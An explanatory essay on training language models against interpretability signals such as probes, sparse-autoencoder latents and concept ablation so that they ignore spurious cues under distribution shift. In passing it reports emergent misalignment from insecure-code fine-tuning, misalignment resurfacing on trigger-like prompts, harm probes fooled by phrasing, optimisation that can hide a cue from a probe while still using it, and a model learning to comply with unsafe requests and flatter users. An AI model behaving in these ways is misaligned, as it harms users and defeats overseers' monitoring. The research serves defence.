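# Using interpretability signals as training targets to make language models more robust under distribution shift

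## Spurious features, distribution shift and what can be read inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Pretraining on a very large body of text gives the model general knowledge and fluency. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a much smaller, chosen dataset so that it becomes good at one task, such as sorting customer reviews, or answers in a certain style. The fine-tuning loss measures only how well the model's outputs match that dataset. If an irrelevant property of the examples correlates with the right answers, relying on that property can lower the loss as much as doing the task would.

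A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on, which may come from other customers, another product line or another year. A spurious feature is a property of the input that predicts the label (the right answer) in the training data but not under the shift of interest. Hardly any feature is spurious in itself, so whether relying on one does harm depends on where people use the model. Grass, for example, is a good sign of a cow as long as all the photographs come from farms. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects similar cases, including a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token on the image, and to combine this with the hospital's rate of pneumonia. It did well on scans from the hospitals it was trained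 on but not on scans from new ones.

The usual remedies change the data or each example's weight in training. A newer and much smaller line of work measures some quantity inside the model that indicates which concept the model represents or uses, then uses that measurement to guide what the model learns in fine-tuning.

### A thousand reviews

Suppose a firm fine-tunes a model to label reviews as positive or negative, using 1,000 examples, 500 of each. By accident of how the reviews were collected, one cue word appears in 95% of the positive ones (475) and 5% of the negative ones (25). Suppose also that a review's content, meaning the customer's opinion, is enough to label it correctly 90% of the time, with or without the cue word. The other 10% of reviews are sarcastic or muddled.

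A model that uses only the cue gets 950 of the 1,000 reviews right (95%), while one that uses only the content gets 90% right. Training that minimises average error can therefore favour the cue, even though it is the worse rule.

If the content is treated as simply positive or negative, combining it with the cue is no more accurate than using the cue alone. The cue multiplies the odds that a review is positive by 19 (95 to 5), and content that reads as negative divides them by 9 (90 to 10). When the two conflict, the odds are still 19 to 9 in favour of the cue, so the best guess always follows the cue and is right 95% of the time. A graded reading of the content would let a very emphatic review override the cue. A model can therefore represent the content well and still decide by the cue.

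Suppose the firm now uses the model on a website where the cue is reversed, appearing in 5% of the positive and 95% of the negative reviews. The cue-only model's accuracy falls to 5%, while the content-only model's stays at 90%. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on test data like the training data, here 95% for the cue-only model. Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on data that differ from the training data in a stated way. The difference must be stated because accuracy depends on it. On a third website, where the cue appears in half of the reviews in each class, the cue-only model would score 50%.

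Averages conceal where the errors fall. Combining the label with the cue gives four groups:

| Group | Training reviews | Cue-only model | Content-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, cue present | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Positive, cue absent | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| Negative, cue present | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| Negative, cue absent | 475 | 100% | 90% |

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest figure in such a column, which is 0% for the cue-only model and 90% for the other. It is useful because accuracy on any new mixture of these four groups is a weighted average of the four accuracies, so it cannot fall below the lowest. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, make the same point about loss, that guarding against every mixture of the groups amounts to guarding against the worst group. This guarantee covers only changes in the mixture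 of groups, not reviews in another language or a second cue that nobody thought of.

Their language experiment has the same structure as the reviews. The task in the MultiNLI dataset is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. The crowd workers who wrote the examples often put words like "never" and "nobody" in the contradictions, so negation became a cue for contradiction. Dividing the three labels by whether negation is present gives six groups, and the smallest (sentences that follow and contain a negation) has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. After ordinary fine-tuning, BERT, a small language model of the time, reached 82.5% accuracy on average and 65.7% on its worst group. Both figures are for held-out examples from the same source, so they reflect only a shift in the mix of groups.

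### Why the training data may not settle it

Sagawa and colleagues found that BERT was at least 99.9% accurate on the training examples, even for the worst group. Because a large network can memorise examples, a model in the review example can reach 100% training accuracy in two ways. It can follow the cue and memorise the 50 exceptions, or follow the content and memorise the 100 reviews whose labels don't match their content. Both solutions fit the labels equally well, so the outcome depends on which one gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of the model's weights) reaches more easily. We should expect the model to follow the cue, because a single word is easy to detect and leaves fewer exceptions to memorise.

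The problem is worse when the cue is right 100% of the time. The two groups of 25 are then empty, so the training data has no examples on which following the cue gives a wrong answer. Robust training methods, which reweight examples or change the objective to protect weak groups without reading the model's internals, have no examples from those groups to reweight. A held-out test set from the same source cannot measure the problem, because those groups are empty there too. Any fix has to come from outside the dataset. One option is data augmentation, which adds altered or new examples so that the cue no longer predicts the label. Another is a person's knowledge of what the model should not rely on.

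In a small demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. Shape, location and the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) each solve the task. The network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes could appear anywhere. Nothing in the training images identified shape as the intended rule. A convolutional network, which processes all parts of an image in the same way, would not have taken this particular shortcut, so the choice of rule came from the architecture rather than the data.

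Increasing model size alone does not seem to prevent reliance on spurious correlations, at least among small models. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) varied the strength of a spurious correlation in models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters. It reports that stronger correlations reduced both the recall of facts and the rate at which models declined to answer about unknown people, and that larger size did not lessen these effects. Even the largest of these models is small by current standards. The unknown people in the test also had names drawn to match those of the known ones, so this is closer to an in-distribution result than to a test under shift.

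In a model that writes free text, the "label" is a whole answer and the spurious feature can be something as diffuse as a tone. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, apply the idea to emergent misalignment, the finding by Betley and colleagues (2025) that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. Every example in that dataset carries two things: the task of writing vulnerable code, and the persona of somebody who hides the vulnerability on purpose. The two never come apart, which makes this a 100% cue. On their account one can write the model's answer *y* to a prompt *x* as a mixture over personas *p*:

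P(y | x) = Σₚ P(y | x, p) · P(p | x)

In the mixture-of-personas account, fine-tuning pushes P(p | x), the distribution over personas p given a prompt x, towards the malicious persona for all prompts, including those about history or personal advice. In a control that Betley and colleagues ran, the same insecure code came with an educational purpose, and the broad misalignment did not appear. This is good evidence that the framing matters. It does not demonstrate that the model contains a mixture of personas, though that is a plausible account of what happens inside it.

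Mixing ordinary safety examples into a fine-tuning dataset that causes misalignment suppresses most of the misalignment, but *ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) observes that it returns when a prompt resembles the original fine-tuning data. In the mixed data, that context still occurs only with bad answers, so it becomes the spurious feature. The paper's remedy is to augment the data by copying half of the safety examples and inserting a sentence from a random training prompt into each copy, leaving the good answer unchanged.

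### What can be read

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for the token, called an activation, which often contains several thousand numbers. Later layers work from these activations and not from the text, so the activations must contain, in some form, whatever the model has extracted from a review and goes on to use.

A concept direction is a direction in activation space that measures how strongly a concept is present. For an activation *z* and a direction *w* of length one, the strength is the projection w·z. The usual way to find a concept direction is to take pairs of texts that differ only in the concept and subtract their activations. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) gives the classic example, in which the step from "women" to "men" roughly equals the step from "queen" to "king". Such pairs are hard to find among the 1,000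 reviews because most reviews with the cue are positive. Subtracting the average activations of reviews with and without the cue would therefore mix the cue with genuine approval. This method also assumes that the model stores concepts linearly, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that this assumption is really a family of hypotheses. Once a direction is found, concept ablation removes the concept's component from the activation, giving z − (w·z)w, and steering adds or subtracts a multiple of the direction, giving z ± cw.

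A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a concept from a model's activations, without changing the model. If a probe can tell from layer 12 whether a review contained the cue word, that layer's activations contain the information. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) stresses that such a result supports few conclusions. A flexible probe may have memorised its training set, so he recommends comparing it with a probe trained on randomised labels. A model can also encode a concept without using it to produce its output. He cites an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes recovered a property that was useless for the model's task because it had been constant throughout the training data for that task. A probe for the cue word would probably succeed on both the cue-only and the content-only review model.

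Principal components can be computed without labels. Given many activations, the first component is the direction along which they vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. A component may not correspond to a concept, so a person has to judge by reading the texts whose activations lie at its two ends.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary. The reason for wanting one is that single neurons are hard to interpret. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, mention a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The likely cause is superposition: the model packs in more features than it has neurons by spreading each over many of them. The SAE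 first encodes the activation and then rebuilds it:

h = ReLU(z·W_enc + b_enc)

ẑ = h·W_dec + b_dec

Here *h* has far more entries than *z*, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each entry of the dictionary, with its activation strength on a given token, is a latent. Training minimises

‖z − ẑ‖² + α‖h‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second is the sum of the latents' strengths and pushes most of them to zero. A larger α leaves fewer latents active, which makes them easier for people to label but loses more information. So an SAE always leaves part of the activation unexplained, and that part can contain a concept.

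Attributions bear more directly on what a model uses. An attribution is a score for how much an input token or an internal feature contributed to an output. The simplest is the gradient, which measures how much the probability of "positive" would change if part of the input changed slightly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes both token and feature attributions for one model. It scores the prompt's tokens by integrated gradients, which accumulate the gradient along a path from a neutral input to the real one, and ranks internal concepts by their contribution to a passage of output. For the cue-only review model, a sound attribution should put nearly all its weight on a single word.

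Any of these readings counts as an interpretability signal once someone takes it to show which concept the model represents or uses. The signal is also learned or estimated from data, so it can rely on spurious features just as the model can. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts in seven models of 4 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy exceeded 98% on held-out prompts from the training datasets, but it fell by 56 to 99 percentage points on two datasets the probes had never seen, in some cases to nearly zero. A misplaced threshold may explain part of the fall, because both of these datasets contain only harmful prompts, but a further experiment points to surface cues. When Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content and kept the phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread", the probes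 still classed most of the prompts as harmful. When the same innocent requests were paraphrased, the probes classified most of them correctly. A training method that relied on such a probe would teach the model about phrasing rather than harmfulness.

### From reading a signal to training on it

Developers most often use these signals after training. They can monitor a finished model with a probe that flags suspicious activations as the model runs, or steer it at test time by adding or subtracting a direction in its activations. Neither method changes the weights, so if a poor signal causes false alarms or clumsy answers, developers can switch the monitoring or steering off.

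Using an interpretability signal as a training target lets it influence the model's weights. This could produce a model that no longer relies on the spurious cue and needs no extra machinery once deployed. But optimisation then acts on the probe's reading as well as on the model's behaviour, so gradient descent may find weights for which the probe detects no cue even though the cue still determines the answers. Information about a removed concept that remains available elsewhere in the activations is called leakage. Even *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by the interpretability company Goodfire, acknowledges that naive training against a probe tends to ruin the probe and leave the behaviour in place. Goodfire reports variants that have held up in its own experiments, and proposes that developers use different interpretability tools for training and testing.

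A signal can enter training in four ways, and the review model will do for all of them.

The developer can change activations during fine-tuning. Ablating the cue direction on every training step prevents the model from lowering its loss through that direction, so it has to get better at reading content. Steering towards the concept can also work, because the intervention already supplies the concept and training puts less pressure on the weights to learn it. The developer removes the intervention after training.

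The developer can instead add a loss term, without editing the activations directly. Training then minimises the task loss plus λ times a concept penalty, which grows when the model represents or uses the unwanted concept. One possible penalty is the squared projection of the activations onto the cue direction. The weight λ sets how much task performance the developer will give up for a lower penalty.

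Matching attributions requires a rationale, the part of an input that a person marks as the reason for the label. For example, if annotators highlight "broke after two days", the loss rises when the model's attributions fall elsewhere, such as on the cue word. This added loss term constrains what contributes to the output but still allows the model to represent the cue.

Reward shaping adds a term to the reward that training maximises, or subtracts one from it. It suits training in which the model writes whole answers and receives a score for each. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, write the shaped reward as r′ = r − λs, where *s* is a score for the unwanted concept, such as the strength of an SAE latent or the output of a probe. They want it because a single number has to represent many qualities. If people preferred answers that were both accurate and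 flattering, the reward would favour flattery too, and the two qualities couldn't be told apart from the number alone.

Bhalla and colleagues classify the methods differently, grouping steering and reward shaping with two methods that act on the prompt or the dataset. Inoculation prompting asks for the unwanted trait during training so that the model ties it to the request, and data filtering removes examples that express the trait. One borderline case, closest to changing activations, is the method of Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, which removes a concept's direction from the gradient and leaves the activations untouched. They reason that the pretrained model may have a legitimate use for the concept, so only the new reliance on it should be removed.

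The general idea is older than the current tools. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, worked with small networks on images and tables, and added a penalty on input gradients to the ordinary loss. In the compact notation of Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, one of many later refinements, the loss is

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ‖m ⊙ ∇ₓf(x)‖² + β‖θ‖²

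The first term penalizes wrong answers. The second penalizes the model for being sensitive to parts of the input that a person has declared irrelevant. The mask *m* is 1 for those parts and 0 elsewhere. The third term keeps the weights θ small.

Ross and colleagues used a toy dataset of tiny coloured images in two classes, which could be separated perfectly by either of two rules, one about the four corner pixels and one about three pixels in the top row. The network learned the corner rule on every restart. When a penalty suppressed its input gradients at the corners, it switched to the other rule, and 50 annotated examples (0.2% of the data) were enough if every training batch included them. However, Ross and colleagues inferred the switch from those same input gradients, and both rules also held in the test images, so test accuracy could not distinguish them.

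Decoy MNIST is the better evidence because Ross and colleagues measured accuracy on shifted data there. They put a grey patch in a corner of each image of a handwritten digit. The patch's shade indicated the digit in training but was random in the test. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% in the test. When they masked the patches, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as the network's accuracy on images without patches.

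They also ran into a problem that affects any method of this kind. The natural way to choose λ is to try several values and keep the one with the best accuracy on held-out data, but if those data also contain the cue, this favours models that use it. Ross and colleagues suggest raising λ until the two main terms of the loss are about equal in size. When nobody can supply a mask, they train a series of models, each penalised for relying on whatever the earlier ones relied on. An expert then examines the models, and still has to recognise when one relies on a spurious cue.

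## Finding the concepts a model should not rely on

Before training a model not to rely on an unwanted concept, a developer has to identify the concept and represent it as a direction or a list of latents. The review example starts with a known cue word, but a real developer has a dataset and at most a suspicion. If the suspicion is specific, contrasting examples are enough to follow it up. Otherwise, the developer has to extract candidate concepts from the model's activations and then work out what each one means.

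### Contrasting examples

The usual procedure for a concept that somebody already suspects has four steps:

1. Write or generate pairs of texts that differ in the concept and in as little else as possible.
2. Run the model on them and record the activations at one layer, for instance averaged over the tokens of each text.
3. Average the activations of the texts with the concept, do the same for the texts without it, and subtract. This difference in means, scaled to length one, is the concept direction.
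4. Check on new pairs that the projection onto the direction tells the two kinds of text apart.

A linear probe replaces the third step. The developer trains a classifier to separate the two sets, and the classifier's weights give the direction.

Bhalla and colleagues built difference-in-means directions for traits such as formality, overconfidence and a habit of mentioning goblins. For each prompt, GPT-4.1-mini wrote one response with the trait and one neutral response. They used each resulting direction both to detect the trait and to steer towards it. They generated these pairs separately from the training data, which avoids the mixing of cue and approval found in the reviews.

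Suppose the cue word shifts a review's activation by a vector *c*, a positive opinion shifts it by *s*, and the two shifts add up. Of the training reviews with the cue, 95% are positive, against 5% of those without it. The difference in means is then

(c + 0.95s) − 0.05s = c + 0.9s

So the "cue direction" carries nearly the full effect of a positive opinion (*s*), and ablating it would damage the model's ability to read the content of a review, which the developer wants to keep. Comparing reviews within each label fixes this, because subtracting positive reviews without the cue from positive reviews with it leaves only the effect of the cue (*c*). But only 25 positive reviews lack the cue, so the estimate is noisy. If the cue is right 100% of the time, there are no such reviews, and the developer has to get the pairs from somewhere else because the training data can yield only *c* + *s*.

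Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regularization with Sparse Autoencoders for Controllable LLM-based Classification*, object that collecting labelled examples for every possible unwanted concept costs too much. People also can't write examples for a concept they haven't thought of, which I think most practitioners would agree is the bigger limitation.

### Changes in activations

Developers can use principal component analysis to find unwanted concepts in what a model learns from fine-tuning, without guessing the concepts in advance. They fine-tune the model once, run the same texts through the original and fine-tuned models, and subtract the activations token by token. A person then reads the texts that score highest and lowest on each leading component of these differences, interprets the component, and decides whether the model should be learning it. The unwanted components become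 the targets for a second fine-tuning run, which starts from the original model.

This narrows the search to what fine-tuning altered, but the largest changes may be the ones the task needs. In the review model, learning to read opinions and learning the cue both push the answer towards "positive" on mostly the same reviews, so one component could easily contain both. The components also have to be at right angles to each other, although concepts don't have to be. Wu and colleagues reject matrix decomposition, the family of methods that includes principal component analysis, because it doesn't produce fine-grained features.

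### Describing an SAE's latents

A sparse autoencoder produces tens of thousands of candidate concepts, far more than a person can read, so a language model does most of the labelling. Wu and colleagues wanted to train simple classifiers to detect toxic requests, predict which of two responses people prefer, and diagnose a disease from a conversation. The classifiers would take as input the activations of Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

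They trained an SAE with 65,536 latents on about 711,000 user queries. Many latents never fired on the data for a given task, so they continued training the SAE on that data and made the inactive latents reconstruct whatever the others had missed. For toxic requests, this cut the number of inactive latents from 29,498 to 12,185 and roughly halved the reconstruction error.

For each latent, they then collected the ten short texts that activated it most. GPT-4o-mini summarised what the texts had in common, or answered that it could not tell, and in a separate conversation checked its summary against them. It then used human-written criteria to grade whether the concept was relevant to the task as "Yes", "Probably", "Maybe" or "No". A latent that fired on requests for a boss's home address got a "Yes" for toxicity, while latents for the word "According" and for repairs with glue got a "No".

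Wu and colleagues treat a latent as unintended if it has a clear meaning and any grade other than "Yes". (An appendix to their paper gives a looser rule, which spares latents graded "Probably", so it is uncertain which one they applied.)

Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, use a much stricter test. Their method, CAST, fine-tunes a model to predict from a hospital discharge note whether the patient will die within 30 days. The unwanted concepts are artefacts of how hospitals write and store notes, such as line breaks, list markers and the placeholders that replace patients' names. In each of three runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reads the ten contexts that activate a latent most, assigns the latent to one of seven categories, and judges whether it relates to mortality. CAST suppresses a latent only if Gemini classifies it as a formatting or de-identification artefact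 and judges it unrelated to mortality in every run.

Mu and Chen report agreement for twelve combinations of model, layer and SAE type. All three runs agreed on mortality for 82.6 to 87.7% of latents, and on artefacts for 87.9 to 93.3%. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.707 to 0.749 for mortality and 0.749 to 0.806 for artefacts. These figures include all the latents that are obviously not artefacts, on which agreement is easy. Of the latents that at least one run labelled an artefact, only 44.3 to 51.2% met the full criterion.

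The two rules lead to opposite mistakes. Wu and colleagues remove anything that isn't clearly relevant, so they lose a useful latent if it is graded only "Probably", as a latent for late deliveries might well be in the review model. Mu and Chen remove only clear artefacts, which protects clinical evidence but leaves in any spurious concept outside their two categories. Their rule would keep the cue word in the reviews, since it is neither formatting nor a placeholder, whereas Wu and colleagues' rule would probably remove it.

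Neither rule uses the training labels. Removing a latent that is irrelevant to the task gains little if the latent is also unrelated to the label. A concept that sounds relevant can also be spurious. For example, a latent for the word "refund" would look like a reasonable sign of an unhappy customer, even if it predicted unhappiness on only one website.

### Auditing preference data before training

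Bhalla and colleagues start from the labels instead. Each example in their preference data has a prompt, a response the annotator chose and one the annotator rejected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to make the chosen responses more likely relative to the rejected ones. The model can pick up any concept that is more common in the chosen responses, as in the example of accurate but flattering answers. They audit the data for such concepts before training begins.

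They examined Dolci, an open preference dataset, with an SAE trained on layer 24 of a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. The audit comes in two versions.

The feature-conditioned version starts from a concept in the responses and asks where in the dataset the labels favour or disfavour it. It works as follows:

1. Group latents that tend to fire together into clusters, each standing for one broader concept.
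2. Group the examples by which of these concepts appear in either response, ignoring which response won.
3. For each example and concept, compute the share of the cluster's latents that fire above a small threshold in the chosen response, minus the share that do so in the rejected one. If three of four latents fire in the chosen response and one in the rejected response, the score is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5.
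4. Subtract the average score outside a group of examples from the average inside it.
5. Repeat the calculation on two halves of the data and keep only the results whose sign is the same in both.

The second step ignores which response won because grouping by winner could build a preference for the concept into the groups and make the result circular. The subtraction in the fourth step removes effects that run through the whole dataset, such as chosen responses being longer and therefore activating more latents. However, it also gives a score of zero to any concept that the labels favour equally everywhere, even though the model would learn it.

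The prompt-conditioned version identifies which response concepts annotators favour for a given kind of prompt. It takes each latent's highest activation over the prompt and over each response, and subtracts the rejected response's value from the chosen one's. It then clusters the prompt latents that activate together, and separately clusters the response latents whose differences are correlated. Finally, it compares the differences for prompts that strongly express a concept with those for the remaining prompts. For example, annotators may seem to favour refusals over the whole dataset, and this comparison can show whether they do so for dangerous prompts, where that is fine, or for ordinary requests for advice, where it is a problem.

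To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues ran DPO, sampled responses from the model before and after, and measured how much each concept had changed. The feature-conditioned predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes (R² = 0.9), and the prompt-conditioned predictions accounted for 58% (R² = 0.58). They think the prompt-conditioned result is lower because many prompt clusters each make up only about 0.1% of the data, too little to change the model noticeably.

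An R² of 0.9 is impressive, but the prompts came from Dolci itself, so the figure doesn't measure prediction under a distribution shift. The same SAE also produced both the predictions and the measurements, so a concept missing from its dictionary would be missing from both and would not lower R².

The feature-conditioned audit found examples in Dolci that reward compliance with unsafe requests. A separate safety evaluation offers some support for this finding, since the model scored lower on safety after DPO than before it. The prompt-conditioned audit found narrower habits that became more common after training, including agreeing with users' speculative physics and adding links to answers on sensitive topics. A person still had to decide which of these habits were unwanted.

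### Split, mixed and missing concepts

SAEs often split one concept across several latents. Ablating one of them leaves the rest of the concept in place, which is why Bhalla and colleagues work with clusters. A related fault is absorption, where a specific latent takes over part of a more general one. *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a latent for words starting with S that comes to fire only on short ones. Its top ten texts would all start with S, so a labelling model could not detect that the latent misses longer words.

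A latent can also be too broad for any label to be right. Wu and colleagues found one for toxic requests that responds both to smuggling bombs onto planes and to fees for checked bags. Its label was "Yes", so the classifier may keep using it, and some harmless questions about luggage may look toxic. But suppressing it would have removed useful evidence.

The dictionary also lacks some concepts, and which ones it lacks depends partly on chance. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained three SAEs from different random starting points on the same activations from Pythia-70M, a very small research model. By a strict matching criterion, the three SAEs shared fewer than 2% of their live latents. Penalizing the size of the SAE's weights raised this to about 35%, but in the SAEs they examined most closely, it also cut the number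 of live latents from 16,384 to 1,699. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary. A developer who repeats the search with a new random seed should not expect the same list of candidates, with or without the penalty.

### How far dictionaries differ

A benchmark called spurious correlation removal measures the effect of these faults. It uses short biographies labelled with profession and gender. In the biased training set, all the professors might be men and all the nurses women, so a classifier trained to predict profession can rely on gender. The test set is balanced, so the mixture of groups shifts between training and testing.

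The evaluator uses a gender probe to find the latents that contribute most to gender, sets them to zero, and measures the accuracy of the modified classifier on the balanced set. The score is

S = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

Here A_base is the accuracy of the biased classifier, A_abl is its accuracy after ablation, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. A score of 1 means that ablation closes the whole gap between A_base and A_oracle. If the biased classifier were 60% accurate and the oracle 90%, a score of 0.05 would mean that ablation raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points.

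In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) ran this test on four pairs of professions with SAEs for Pythia-70M, ablating 20 latents each time. A single large SAE scored between 0.006 and 0.047. Combining eight SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights did worse, at 0.003 to 0.021. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that the combined dictionary contained many near-copies of the gender latents, so removing 20 left others in place. Their best method, which trained eight SAEs in sequence, each on what the earlier ones had failed to reconstruct, scored 0.013 to 0.066, closing less than 7% of the gap.

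Narayanaswamy and colleagues got much higher scores with a different type of SAE and larger models. They also tried a change to SAE training, replacing 30% of the tokens in the text with "..." at random, so that words which usually occur together no longer always do. Their scores, here in percent, depend heavily on how many latents may be active for each token:

| Model and SAE training | 20 active | 40 active | 80 active | 160 active |
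|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, ordinary | 19.8 | 25.8 | 20.1 | 8.4 |
| Pythia-160M, masked | 20.3 | 25.0 | 27.6 | 20.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ordinary | 22.8 | 23.0 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, masked | 21.2 | 30.1 | 30.7 | 32.8 |

The set-ups differ too much to compare these numbers with those of Gadgil and colleagues. Within the table, the score for ordinary SAEs on Pythia-160M is three times as high in the best setting as in the worst, even though the model, layer and dictionary size are the same. Masking helps a lot in some columns and hurts slightly in others. Without repeated runs, differences of about one point mean little.

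All of these tests are also easier than the real problem, because the evaluator knows that gender is the spurious concept and has labels for it. When such labels exist, an ordinary probe may be the better tool. Narayanaswamy and colleagues tested probes on eight datasets that differed from the probes' training data. Masking improved the probes on SAE latents, but probes on raw activations still did better.

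### Labels that are wrong every time

Running a labelling model three times catches random errors, but not an error the model makes every time it sees the same ten contexts. Mu and Chen list a latent labelled "COPD exacerbation", a flare-up of chronic lung disease, among the concepts that most strongly push predictions towards death. Their appendix describes it more fully as "worsening of existing symptoms or emergence of new symptoms", and the sample context mentions a temperature above 101.5, worsening pain and drainage. That looks like the standard advice on when to call a doctor. If so, the latent has more to do with boilerplate text than with lung disease. The labelling model also judged 71 to 80% of all latents to be related to mortality, which seems too high. Mu and Chen acknowledge that having clinicians validate the labels would be a stronger check.

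Wu and colleagues report a similar case, where the task is to predict which response people prefer. One latent fires on texts that mention a Japanese mayonnaise, two video games, a George Harrison song and the Goldberg Variations. GPT-4o-mini described the latent as references to diverse cultural items and graded it relevant to helpfulness. The description "names of particular things" would fit the texts at least as well, and it is much less obvious that a classifier should reward such names.

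Even an accurate description of a latent covers only when it fires. Jedryszek and Crook tested whether good descriptions also predict the effect of steering, which means adding the latent's direction to the activations. They scored each description by how well a second language model could use it to predict where the latent fires. They then steered with the latent, and GPT-5.1 judged whether the text moved towards the described concept. Steering succeeded in only 6.3% of attempts with ordinary SAEs and 13.0% with the weight penalty. The correlation between description score and steering success was 0.06 and 0.14, respectively. A developer who suppresses a latent because of its description is therefore relying on a weak link between what activates the latent and what it does.

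### Concepts that are readable but unused

A candidate list may include many concepts that the model encodes but never uses, and there is no reason to target those in training. Leaving out a concept because it looks minor in the activations is a worse error, since the model may come to rely on that concept during fine-tuning.

Experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, tested how well one predicts the other. They used 37 text features, each with two values, such as Spanish or English, code or prose, and confident or hedged. In each contest, a classifier was trained on data in which two features always agreed. For example, one class might contain only Spanish code and the other only English prose. The classifier was then tested on Spanish prose and English code, which showed which feature it had learned to follow under a shift.

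After 1,326 of these contests, each feature had a strength, much like a chess rating. The difference between two strengths predicts how firmly a classifier will follow one feature over the other:

log-odds in favour of A over B ≈ s_A − s_B

The ratings predicted the winner of a held-out pair 92.4% of the time for fine-tuned models and 96.5% of the time for probes. But a feature's strength for probes was only weakly correlated with its strength for fine-tuning. Probes mostly relied on whichever feature changed the average activation more. Fine-tuned models relied on some features, especially short trigger strings inserted into the text, far more than those features' effect on the activations would suggest. A cue word in a review is much like such a trigger, so a developer who ranked candidates by their effect on the average activation could miss it.

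The token position at which activations are read also matters. The size of a feature's effect at the final token, just before the model answers, had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the feature's strength in fine-tuning. The correlation was 0.63 when the effect was averaged over the passage. An AI agent did much of the work in these experiments and nobody reviewed the code in detail, so the exact figures are provisional.

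Mu and Chen rank latents by attribution instead, scoring each latent *j* in a document by

A_j = Σₜ z_tj (∇ₜs · d_j)

where z_tj is the latent's activation at token *t*, d_j its direction in activation space, and ∇ₜs the gradient of the model's score for death with respect to the activation at that token. This estimates how much the score would fall if one removed the latent. On 30 held-out documents, the estimates ranked latents almost exactly as actual removal did (a rank correlation of 0.976), although their sizes were off by about 38% on average.

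A developer could fine-tune once, rank the latents this way, and have an expert check the labels of the top few hundred. Mu and Chen propose the ranking for such reviews, but they don't use it to choose which latents CAST suppresses. They subtract every latent that meets their artefact criterion, however small its influence, because an artefact that barely affects the decision at one hospital could still shift it at another.

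## Removing or adding a concept's activation during fine-tuning

The most direct way to use a concept direction or a list of latents in fine-tuning is to remove the unwanted concept from the activations, or add it to them, as the model trains.

### Projecting a concept out

Much of the later work on removal builds on concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT). Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation*, presented it at a workshop, with SAE latents as the targets. Their longer paper of the same year, *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, added principal components and a test on emergent misalignment. The method has four steps:

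1. Find directions for the unwanted concepts, using only the training data or the fine-tuned model's answers to ordinary chat prompts.
2. Go back to the original model and fine-tune it again. In every training pass, project those directions out of the activations, so that later layers work from what remains.
3. Compute the loss as usual and send the gradient back through the projection.
4. After training, switch the projection off.

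For a single direction, the projection is ordinary concept ablation, z′ = z − (w·z)w. If z = (2, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), the concept's strength is w·z = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2w = (1.2, 1.6) leaves (0.8, −0.6), where the concept's strength is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.

Removing several directions is more complicated because SAE latents are rarely at right angles to each other. Suppose the developer also wants to remove (1, 0). The two directions together span the whole plane, so the correct result is (0, 0). Subtracting the two components separately gives (−1.2, −0.6), because the directions overlap and their shared part is subtracted twice. The developer therefore has to convert the directions into a set at right angles that spans the same space, then subtract the components along those.

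In the review example, the cue predicted the training labels more accurately than the content did. If the projection hides the cue completely, the model can best lower the loss by reading the content. The projection also removes the gradient's component along *w* before the gradient reaches the earlier layers, so nothing pushes those layers to represent the cue more strongly.

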